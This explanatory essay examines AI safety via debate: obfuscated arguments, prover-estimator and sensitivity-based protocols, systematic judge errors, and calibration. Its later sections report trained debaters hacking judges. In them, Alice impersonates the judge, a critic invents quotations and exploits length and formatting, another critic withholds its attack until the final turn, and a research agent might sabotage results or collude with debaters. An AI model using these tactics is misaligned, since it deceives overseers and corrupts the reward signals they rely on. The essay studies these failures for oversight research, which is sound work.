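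Having Alice write out every step gives up much of what made debate attractive, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. An AI system may solve a problem in far fewer steps than it would need to explain the solution to a person. Suppose Alice reasons in 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 simpler steps to explain. A full explanation has a million steps. If she writes out her own 1,000 and then explains only the one that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. But Bob has to find the flawed step, and he may know only that there is one. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by having Alice write out all million steps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still counted obfuscated arguments among the open problems of debate.

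One attempted repair was to let Bob test Alice on problems whose answers he already knows. In the prime example, he multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the ranges for this new number. He knows where its factors are, so if she claims to know that every range is empty, he can show that the claim is false. This works only if Bob can make up such problems and Alice cannot distinguish them from the real one. For some problems built on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that nobody can reverse, making up a single solved example is as hard as solving the original problem.

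### Making the liar find the mistake

Prover-estimator debate changes who has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then picks which sub-claim the debate continues on and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. In the older protocol, Bob picked the sub-claim.

The four logical claims show the effect. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Every claim then has a 75 percent chance of being true, while F, which needs all four, has none. Alice picks a claim and says that 75 percent is too low. If the judge finds the claim true, she gains the difference between 1 and 0.75, and if the judge finds it false, she loses 0.75. Her average gain is

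¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0.

Alice could do better if she knew where her mistake was, because she would then always pick a true claim. But the two debaters are copies of one model or close to it, so Bob can be expected to know where it is too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs only moderately more computation than hers and gives probabilities she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth.

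An honest Alice needs a different kind of protection. Suppose that F and all four of its sub-claims are true, and Bob again says that one of the sub-claims is false. Alice can pick any of them, say that Bob's 75 percent is too low, and gain 0.25 every time. But if her argument had 1,000 sub-claims, Bob could give each one 99.9 percent, still insist that F is false, and lose only 0.001. Alice gains almost nothing from an honest argument that needs all 1,000 sub-claims to be true, and nothing from a dishonest one, so the judge can hardly tell them apart.

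This is why the protocol needs stable decompositions. Let z be the true answers to the sub-claims and M the rule that turns them into an answer to the main claim. Let z′ be random answers that differ from z on each sub-claim with probability at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

P(M gives a different answer on z′ than on z) ≤ ρε.

If ρ is 4, Bob cannot deny a true claim outright without being wrong by at least 25 percentage points on one of its sub-claims, and an honest Alice can pick that sub-claim. Bob might also contradict himself between rounds, giving a low probability to a claim and then high probabilities to everything that supports it. Alice earns a reward in each round for predicting the direction of such an inconsistency. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from one level to the next because Bob's error can shrink by that factor.

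With *d* levels, an honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob can push her average close to zero, even if her decomposition is unstable. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because the protocol rejects some true claims but does not reward false ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability. An earlier preprint defined it using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed the mistake.

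The theorem is useful only if every split has a handful of sub-claims, because the amount of computation Bob needs contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and a 90-digit number for 99.

A further question is whether people and models can find stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support a claim, and ask whether a judge could recognize that the evidence is independent. To see why independence matters, suppose that 66 of 99 papers support a finding, and that each of the 66 has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The majority disappears if at least 17 are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 5,000. If the papers share data or methods and tend to fail together, it can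 be as high as 39 percent.

Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments, because prover-estimator debate does not solve the examples in the original post. Those examples required telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and the protocol rejects both. A proof fails the stability condition because it needs every step to be right. Anything a model has learned only from patterns in large amounts of data, such as how to translate a language without paired texts, also fails unless someone can find a compact and stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical sub-claims to Lean and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That seems sensible, though a legal or engineering argument can also depend on a chain of steps that nobody can write in Lean.

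### How much checking an argument needs

Li and colleagues went back to letting Bob choose the sub-claim, but they gave him a way to choose well without knowing which one is false. He may also object that Alice's decomposition is too sensitive, in which case she loses at once.

In their example, a finding stands if most of 99 papers are sound and support it. The decomposition is too sensitive if 50 papers meet that condition, but acceptable if two thirds do. The two cases differ in their fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which can be computed by hand here. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight over all sub-claims is ρ, the same ρ as in the definition of stability.

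If Alice says that 66 papers support the finding, reversing 17 of them flips the majority. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the condition, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says 50, reversing any one flips the majority, so each needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50.

| Alice's claim | Papers she must have lied about if the finding is false | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a lie |
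|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 support it, and all 99 must | At least 1 | 99 | At least 1 in 99 |
| 50 support it, and most must | At least 1 | 50 | At least 1 in 50 |
| 66 support it, and most must | At least 17 | 3.9 | At least 1 in 3.9 |
| 90 support it, and most must | At least 41 | 2.2 | At least 1 in 2.2 |

Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her lies would flip it, so her lies must together weigh at least 1 out of a total of ρ, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He has to understand how the argument fits together, but he does not have to know anything about the papers. The minimum-weight condition can also hurt Alice when she is honest. If exactly 50 papers support the finding, she loses unless she can find another way to argue for it.

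When the debate goes down several levels, the chances at each level multiply. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a lying Alice has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of losing a given debate, so 191 debates are enough to catch her with 95 percent confidence. The full tree has 99³ leaves, nearly a million. At five levels, the figures are about 3,070 debates and 9.5 billion leaves. In general, the number of debates grows as ρᵈ and the number of leaves as qᵈ.

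This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because it works on each individual question, not just on average, and because the honest strategy is best for each debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy exists only once Alice's strategy is fixed, which makes training harder.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box that only answers questions. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole tree of claims and can ask the black box *m* questions about the leaves. For any such checker, there is a set of leaves whose answers, if all reversed, would change the top answer, and the checker has at most an *m*/ρᵈ chance of asking about at least one of them. To be right 95 percent of the time however people would have answered, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions,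 which is 58 for the example with three levels. The bound assumes that no two leaves ask the same question. It also explains why Barnes and Christiano could find no way around the problem. For a long chain of steps that must all hold, ρ is as large as the number of steps, so a checker that relies on the black box has no shortcut.

### Training small models to play it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play a version of the prover-estimator game on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover claimed that an answer was correct and broke that claim into parts, and the estimator assigned probabilities to the parts. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters. When a debate reached a leaf, larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged it several times,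 and the majority decided.

After every round of debates, the estimator was trained to bring its probabilities closer to those verdicts. After every fifth round, the prover was trained by reinforcement learning to find sub-claims on which the estimator was wrong and to reach correct answers. Training ran for up to 100 rounds.

Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's measured distance from its starting point stayed flat, so it was still playing almost as it had before training. In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level even though it had access to the passage. An eight-billion-parameter model did no better in 120 rounds, which took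 four days.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn in training, rather than to the small size of their models, but their results do not settle the question. They list small models, shallow debates and a lack of supervision for the decompositions among the study's limitations, and if the prover cannot write a relevant sub-claim, the experiment does not test the incentives. They also did not try any deliberately obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that training does not make the protocol work when the players are weak. It leaves open whether a strong model would learn to obfuscate and whether the estimator would stop it.

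They found that the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness, and their first recommendation is to start with leaf claims that a program can check.

### The verdict at the bottom

Barnes and Christiano are right that a judge who never errs on a leaf is not enough. The prime-number example shows this, since the judge only has to divide one number by another. The remedies address a real gap, but each ends with a person settling a claim, and the proofs for these remedies treat that person's answer as the truth.

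Prover-estimator debate gives the judge's answer at the leaf more weight than anything else. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the reward in the last round is 64 times as large as the reward in the first, so that an honest Alice can recover there whatever she lost earlier. An error by the judge at the leaf therefore outweighs all the earlier rounds.

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the judge's errors add up across debates. If Alice is honest and the judge is always right, she wins all 191 debates that the protocol needs to catch a liar at three levels. If the judge wrongly rejects one true leaf in a hundred, she has about a 15 percent chance of winning them all. A developer could allow a few losses, but would then need to know how often this judge errs on this kind of claim, since a liar loses only about one debate in 64 even when the judge makes no errors.

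Systematic errors in human judgement are worse than random ones. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, the researcher Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses among them, so she can steer the debate to a gloomy one that is true. If Bob predicts the judge's biased answer, his probabilities become inconsistent between rounds, and if he gives the true one, he loses at the leaf. Irving replied that a protocol might be made robust to some kinds of bias, but that debate is a quick way to evaluate a large computation made of human judgements, and a systematic bias can make that computation unsafe even without obfuscation.

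## The case that judges err in patterns and debaters learn them

Suppose a judge settles 90 percent of leaf claims correctly. If judges err independently, a developer can remove most of the errors by taking a majority vote among five, which is right on 99.1 percent of claims. But if the five share a misconception and all get the same claims wrong, their majority is still right on only 90 percent.

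A systematic error is a mistake that judges make in the same direction each time. An accuracy score of 90 percent does not show whether the errors are systematic. If five judges are each 90 percent accurate and err independently, they disagree with one another on about 41 percent of claims. Five judges who share all their misconceptions never disagree, but majority voting cannot correct their errors. A developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore prefer the second panel.

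In the theory of debate as Holland and colleagues set it out, each answer from the human oracle is an independent draw, even when the judge repeats a question, so the theory accounts only for random errors. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, or rephrasing the question, though only rephrasing might help when everyone shares the same misconception.

### Where a liar puts the falsehood

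Suppose a debate about a medical screening programme depends on one test. One person in 100 has the disease. The test detects 90 percent of people who have it and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of those who don't. Alice claims that someone who tests positive probably has the disease.

Among 1,000 people, ten have the disease and nine of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only nine of the 108 people who test positive are ill, or one in 12, so Alice's claim is false. Every judge who considers the test's 90 percent accuracy but forgets how rare the disease is will accept her claim.

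The same judge might do well if asked at the leaf for the numbers of ill and healthy people who test positive. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that if people are systematically wrong about some questions, the process that debate imitates has to use different ones. But Alice writes the sub-claims, and here she benefits from the judge's error.

Suppose a dispute could end at any of 100 leaves, and the judge is right on 95 of them and wrong on the five that involve rare conditions. If the leaf were picked at random, the judge would be wrong 5 percent of the time. But a dishonest Alice arranges her sub-claims so that the only false one is among those five. Bob sees that it is false and challenges it. The judge rules against him, so her lie succeeds nearly every time.

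A dishonest Bob can use the same five leaves against an honest Alice. If her argument includes the true claim that someone who tests positive is probably healthy, he challenges that claim and the judge rejects it. Alice can protect herself only by making her case without such claims. If her argument uses ten of the 100 leaves, chosen without regard to the judge's weaknesses, it has a 42 percent chance of including at least one of the five. If it uses 50, the chance is 97 percent. Debate is meant for long arguments, which are the most likely to include a claim that Bob can attack this way.

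Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's errors without a theory of the judge's psychology. Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers contain something that makes the judge wrongly score them above all the others. If a developer draws 20 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will be one of these 64 percent of the time. With 50 answers, the chance is 92 percent. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection thousands of times. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies the point to AI systems that do safety research, arguing that optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

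Replacing people with AI judges does not obviously help, because copies of one model have the same misconceptions. The same paper predicts that shared weights, data and training will make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's. The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

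Random errors can also turn into systematic ones. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the "Dodging" post, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, and that manipulation tends to push the mistakes in a predictable direction. A debater who can confuse or hurry the judge can therefore raise the judge's error rate above what the developer measured under calmer conditions.

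### One strike in 64 debates

Repetition makes the judge's errors more costly in the protocol of Li and colleagues, which rejects Alice's claim if she loses a single run.

In the earlier example, with three levels and a judge who wrongly rejects 1 percent of true leaves, an honest Alice has a 53 percent chance of losing none of 64 runs, and a lying Alice has a 19 percent chance.

Counting losses takes many more runs than acting on the first loss. An honest Alice would lose 1 percent of her runs and a lying Alice about 2.5 percent, so telling them apart with 95 percent reliability takes around 800 runs.

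All of these figures depend on each run reaching a leaf more or less at random, as it does when Bob follows the protocol. If Bob is dishonest and the judge's errors are systematic, he can steer every run to a true leaf that the judge always rejects, and an honest Alice loses all 64. The developer could prevent this by drawing the sub-claims in Bob's place, since the probabilities depend only on Alice's stated answers and the rule that combines them, but Alice would still write the leaves.

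### What the safety case assumes about people

Buhl and colleagues' safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. They assume good human input, meaning that people reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they actually judge in debates. They expect random errors to average out during training, so they require only a limit on systematic error.

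In their plan, a model trained to imitate human judges gives most of the verdicts. A developer therefore has to show both that the human judges are accurate enough and that the model imitates them faithfully.

| What the developer must show | Proposed evidence | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| People judge leaves accurately where the answer is known | Trial debates in fields such as mathematics, compared with the right answers | The result may not carry over to fields without known answers |
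| People judge leaves accurately where nobody knows the answer | Checks that their verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases | People may have biases that nobody has identified |
| The model imitates the judges faithfully | Tests showing that it lacks the ability to scheme | It could misreport human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters |

Buhl and colleagues list as a further gap that nobody knows how much systematic error would be acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the case. To make it easier, they limit the agent to technical questions about AI research and exclude value judgements, on which they expect people to be more biased. They still expect cognitive biases and reasoning failures on technical questions.

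The safety case tolerates some errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could, and then argue that sabotaging a research paper would take more bad actions than the agent can take undetected in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the agent errs on 1 percent of them, and sabotage requires 50 errors. If the errors are independent, the agent will make about ten, and the chance of 50 is practically zero. But if undetected errors cluster on one kind of question, a run devoted to that kind could contain hundreds, while the average error rate over all runs stays at 1 percent.

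The plan also includes further training while the agent is in use, to keep its behaviour from drifting. This training uses the same debates and reward, so it can correct new mistakes that the judges recognize but not old mistakes that they still miss.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater's style can sway human judges when the facts stay the same. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, the one readers of the story had most often blamed.

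The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a particular weakness in judges. Some versions relied on the judge's first impression, some were longer, some used needless jargon, and some contained logical fallacies. They did this to the truthful side as often as to the lying one. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

Verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone. Only 30 percent of participants could say which side had the bias. Those participants chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else, so noticing the tactic may have helped them resist it.

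Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, which suggests they are also biased towards whoever speaks first. But the truthful side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were harder.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and moved none of them the other way. This selection makes the effect larger than it would be for arbitrary rhetoric, although training would also select whatever moved the judge. They told the models which tactics to use in the rewrites, so the experiment does not show that models would discover those tactics on their own.

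Any debater can be verbose or use jargon. If both sides learn these tactics, the effects may largely cancel, leaving the truth advantage smaller but still positive. The error about rare diseases is more serious because it helps only the side whose claim fits the misconception, so an honest debater can't use it.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

The "Dodging" post proposes replacing the assumption that people answer correctly with a weaker one, that they are wrong about at most a small share of questions, though nobody knows which. Let H be the human oracle, μ a probability distribution over questions, and ε a number between 0 and 1. For a question *x* drawn from μ,

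P(H is wrong about *x*) ≤ ε.

Bob then chooses a classifier R that rejects at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. Whenever the judge asks H a rejected question, Bob may replace the answer with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any ε-fraction of the answers.

In the earlier example, the claim is that most of 99 papers support a finding, and the judge answers one question about each paper. If μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions, including these 99, and ε is 0.1 percent, Bob may rewrite ten answers.

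| Papers that support the finding | Papers the judge would accept | After Bob's best rewriting | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 66 | 56 | Alice, rightly |
| 55 | 55 | 45 | Bob, although the finding has a majority |
| 45 | 53, because the judge misreads eight papers | 45 or fewer | Bob, rightly |

In the last row, Alice is lying and relies on a systematic error. Without the new rule she would win, since 53 is a majority of 99. The rule's drawback, shown in the middle row, is that an honest Alice loses when her evidence is thin, so her loss there does not show that the claim is false.

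The researcher Wei Dai raised a problem with this in the comments. Suppose the oracle answers whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Very few of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob can rewrite all of those few answers and stay within his limit. The same thing happens in the example if μ covers a million questions instead of 10,000, because Bob may then rewrite 1,000 answers, including those about all 99 papers. Alice then cannot win, however good her evidence is.

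### Which questions people are usually right about

How much Bob may rewrite therefore depends on the choice of μ, and the "Dodging" post considers two candidates. The natural distribution is roughly that of the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution is that of the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

Judges can have very different error rates on ordinary questions and at the leaves of a debate. Suppose one ordinary question in 1,000 depends on a rare condition, and judges get all of those wrong and everything else right. Their error rate on ordinary questions is 0.1 percent. If trained debaters bring half of their disputes to such questions, the error rate at the leaves is 50 percent. Testing judges on ordinary questions would measure only the 0.1 percent rate.

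Measuring ε against the natural distribution also gives Bob too much power, because the debate may stay within a tiny share of ordinary questions, all of which he can rewrite. Measuring it against the induced distribution limits him. If the leaves are the 99 questions about papers, all equally likely, an ε of 2 percent lets him rewrite only one answer. But this assumption is much stronger, because people must be right about 98 percent of the questions that debaters have an incentive to make misleading.

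Developers can observe the induced distribution, which is its one practical advantage. They can run the trained debaters, collect the leaves and test the judges on the leaves whose answers they can determine. They would have to repeat the test during training, since debaters that could no longer exploit one weakness in the judges would start looking for others.

R is also far too large to write down, since it covers every possible question, so the post represents it with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. The judge asks Cliff whether to reject a question and resets him after each answer, so that he can't adapt to the debate. To enforce the limit, the judge gives Cliff questions drawn from μ and counts how many he rejects. This requires thousands of questions if ε is 0.1 percent, but a model answers them, so it takes no human time.

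Cliff has to know before the debate begins which answers he will reject, and the post concedes that this could be very hard. It may be easier when the errors are systematic. A debater can exploit a pattern of errors repeatedly only if it can recognize the pattern. If Alice can recognize it, Cliff may be able to as well, since he is a copy of an equally capable model.

### Choosing ε

Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions that matter have no known answers to check people against. Irving replied that a developer can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for example on a team of experts with plenty of time, and compare ordinary judges with that team. This also requires knowing μ, which he called hard. Otherwise, he said, the developer can raise ε until debate stops making progress on the tasks it is meant for, then lower it a little.

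Comparing judges with experts reveals only the mistakes that the experts don't share. If judges disagree with the team on 2 percent of sampled questions, and the team is right each time, then ε is at least 2 percent, and nobody knows how much higher it is. In the example with 10,000 questions, even 2 percent would let Bob rewrite 200 answers, twice as many as the argument about the papers contains.

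Irving's alternative is to use the largest ε that leaves debate useful. This avoids the need for known answers but gives up the guarantee, because that ε may be smaller than the share of questions people get wrong. Irving said that this option "isn't amazing", though he expected developers to have to set several safety parameters this way. The ε-fraction protocol would therefore protect against systematic error if ε were set correctly, but nobody currently knows how to find the right value.

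### Training against a language model as judge

Experiments in 2026 began to show what debaters learn from judges that make mistakes. The judges were language models, and the debaters usually worked on problems with known answers. The researchers withheld these answers from training and used them to measure accuracy. When a trained debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, researchers call it judge hacking.

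Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in an American mathematics competition for school students. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not update. It could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. In the comparison condition, a single model called Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate condition, Bob wrote a critique of the solution before the judge decided. One model played both Alice and Bob, and if Alice earned a reward of *r*, Bob earned 1 − *r*.

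The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the average, which should remove most of the random error. Without Bob, Alice still learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of her answers included comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

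| Training | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, scored by the judge | 72.6 percent |
| Alice and Bob, scored by the judge | 74.7 percent |
| Alice alone, scored against the correct answers | 77.3 percent |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the right answers, a modest difference of two percentage points. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate and fell without it, because a developer who does not know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

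Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer texts. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Google DeepMind's own summary of the work. The researchers got their results only after limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, Bob used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the flaw was irrefutable. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution.

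The researchers do not regard a lying Bob as a failure in itself. They compare him to a defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt, and they keep only Alice's first answer after training. In their view, unfair criticism makes Alice write better solutions. But they acknowledge that the word limit may prevent Bob from explaining subtle mistakes. They also suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless the developer adds a safeguard.

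In a further test, the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not that meant agreeing with Alice. Bob learned this slowly, although he quickly became accurate when his task was only to say whether a solution was right. He could tell when Alice was wrong but often could not get the judge to recognize it. Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one depends on the judge recognizing the refutation.

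Google DeepMind contrasts its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems. Their debaters had about 30 billion parameters and their weaker judge about eight billion. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the four-turn version, it first agreed with the proposer, then called the solution incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy continued to rise.

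A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still train the proposer, as long as the truth advantage stays positive, meaning that the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones, a correct solution earns four times as much reward on average. The truth advantage would turn negative if the proposer found a trick that got wrong solutions accepted 30 percent of the time. Wells and colleagues showed results from only one random seed. Their model could already solve most of the problems before training, so they limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

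### Selecting the best of many answers

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training without updating any model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 50,000 calls and about $500 per problem. A weaker model scored the results. The group then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted the highest-scored of up to 20 solutions, and if the critic also selected its most damaging critique.

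The experiment used 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. Selecting the proposer's solutions by the judge's score, with no critic, raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming and proof problems, where it favored solutions that the judge wrongly scored highly. Adding a critique removed much of this effect.

Also selecting the critiques made no measurable difference. That is awkward for debate, which depends on the opponent getting better at finding flaws as the proposer gets better at hiding them. The researchers caution that their problems may have been too easy and their selection too weak for an improved critic to matter. In preliminary experiments, however, Google DeepMind found that critics who did not learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic.

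Picking the best of 20 answers also can't reproduce all the effects of training. During training, a model can learn one trick and use it on every problem, as Alice did when she impersonated the judge. If the trick almost never appears in the original model's answers, a sample of 50 will not contain it.

### From whole solutions to leaves

These judges all assessed complete solutions, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about single-step verifiability. In Google DeepMind's version, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. A judge who noticed a mistake in her reasoning still had to work out the correct answer, because a solution with a flawed step can reach the right result. The researchers acknowledge that this is harder than checking one local error and loses some of debate's theoretical advantage.

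If a debate ended at one short claim, Alice would have no room to impersonate the judge and Bob would have no room for a long critique. Google DeepMind's experiment moved in this direction by limiting word counts, which helped. The training results may therefore overstate how much these tactics would mislead judges at a leaf. But a short leaf doesn't prevent mistakes about the content of the claim. For example, a judge who overlooks how rare a disease is could wrongly accept the short claim "Someone who tests positive probably has the disease."

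## The case for judging the whole debate instead of one step

A judge who forgets how rare a disease is makes a confident mistake. An unsure judge would do less harm by saying so, but the protocols described so far require the judge to accept or reject a final claim. Researchers at New York University and Anthropic instead chose a design in which the judge reads the whole exchange and may leave the question undecided.

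The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes this agenda. Two debaters argue in ordinary, unstructured text for the two possible answers to a question. The judge evaluates the entire argument and doesn't have to focus on a single crux, the point on which the disagreement depends. Developers train the judge extensively on questions with known answers. If neither side makes a complete and convincing case, the debate ends without a winner.

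The debaters have to back factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a verified quotation, a scientific paper or a piece of code. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the agenda, Bowman (2023) explained that the judge should stay at 50-50 if debater A hasn't given fully satisfactory evidence for its answer, even if A has answered every point B made and has argued better throughout.

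Under this rule, the judge no longer treats an unchallenged claim as true. When Alice counted the primes up to 20, the judge accepted most of her figures because Bob did not dispute them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that judges can, in the worst case, decide only when one side has given positive proof, and concedes that this loses some of the original proposal's power. For Alice's count, positive proof means testing all twenty numbers instead of one, and for a count up to a million it means a million tests. Bowman acknowledges that the approach fails when the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

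### What calibration means

Judges are calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, a calibrated judge is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident.

Suppose two judges decide the same 100 debates. In 60 of them the evidence is good, and each judge picks the right answer 57 times. In the other 40 they can only guess, and each is right 20 times. Both judges are 77 percent accurate. But the first reports 95 percent confidence every time, while the second reports 95 percent in the 60 clear debates and 50 percent in the rest.

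The judges in the New York University study earned a score of log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Without the penalty, the scores are:

| Confidence in the chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | −1 | −1 |
| 95 percent | −0.07 | −4.32 |
| 99 percent | −0.01 | −6.64 |

The first judge averages −1.05 per debate and the second −0.57. Someone who always reported 50 percent without reading anything would average −1, so the first judge, who is overconfident, does worse than this despite being right 77 times.

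Confident errors also do more damage in training. In Bowman's description, a debater's reward depends on the judge's confidence in its answer, so neither side gains at 50-50. Over the 100 debates, the overconfident judge strongly rewards a false answer 23 times, while the calibrated judge does so three times. The good and bad rewards in the 40 unclear debates would roughly cancel if the overconfident judge guessed at random, but debaters can learn which way a judge tends to guess and steer towards questions the judge cannot assess. They gain nothing by doing this against a judge who answers 50-50 on such questions.

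### Whether judges know when they cannot tell

The evidence is mixed. In the New York University study, judges relied on debaters' arguments and short quotations from a story they had not read. When they were at least 95 percent confident, they were right 88 percent of the time. Bowman reports that after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 percent of questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also found that people's highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable, although overall accuracy was only 57.6 percent.

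Another measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent gives 0.25. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after reading a debate. After consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed, they worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. Debate thus moved judges from slightly worse than always saying 50 percent to slightly better, while consultancy made them much too confident.

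Debaters can exploit a judge who is well calibrated on average. A judge who is right on 95 percent of the verdicts given with 95 percent confidence may still be wrong whenever a rare disease is involved, and trained debaters would steer disputes toward those cases. To prevent this, the judge would have to be unsure about rare diseases in particular, but a judge who forgets to consider how rare a disease is has no reason to feel unsure. Letting the judge abstain helps only when the judge finds the question confusing, and these questions wrongly seem easy.

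The agenda relies on training to remove such errors. In Anthropic's first experiments, each debater wrote one argument about a hidden passage, and a model trained to judge these arguments improved from 73.1 to 77.7 percent accuracy on new questions. A model that saw only the questions and possible answers stayed at about 67 percent. Bowman suspects that careful human judges who repeatedly lose points to the same fallacy will eventually stop falling for it. He also said that if human reasoning has deep flaws that training cannot remove, "then none of this works". He added that there is little evidence on how worried to be.

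### Bad arguments and their defeaters

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski drops factored cognition, the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. Factored cognition requires a judge to accept a debater's claims about large computations until someone disproves them, and Demski doubts that this is reasonable early in training, when both debaters may be lying.

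Demski relies instead on the assumption that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that shows a person what is wrong with a proposal or an argument. Since a defeater is itself an argument, every bad defeater has a defeater too.

In Demski's game, the judge scores each statement as it arrives, assuming for the moment that nothing will defeat it. A debater who seems to defeat the previous statement gains one point, and the opponent loses two. Debaters lose no points for conceding.

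Suppose someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they have found. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second replies that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The judge finds this decisive. The first debater then says that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The judge finds this decisive too, and the second debater concedes.

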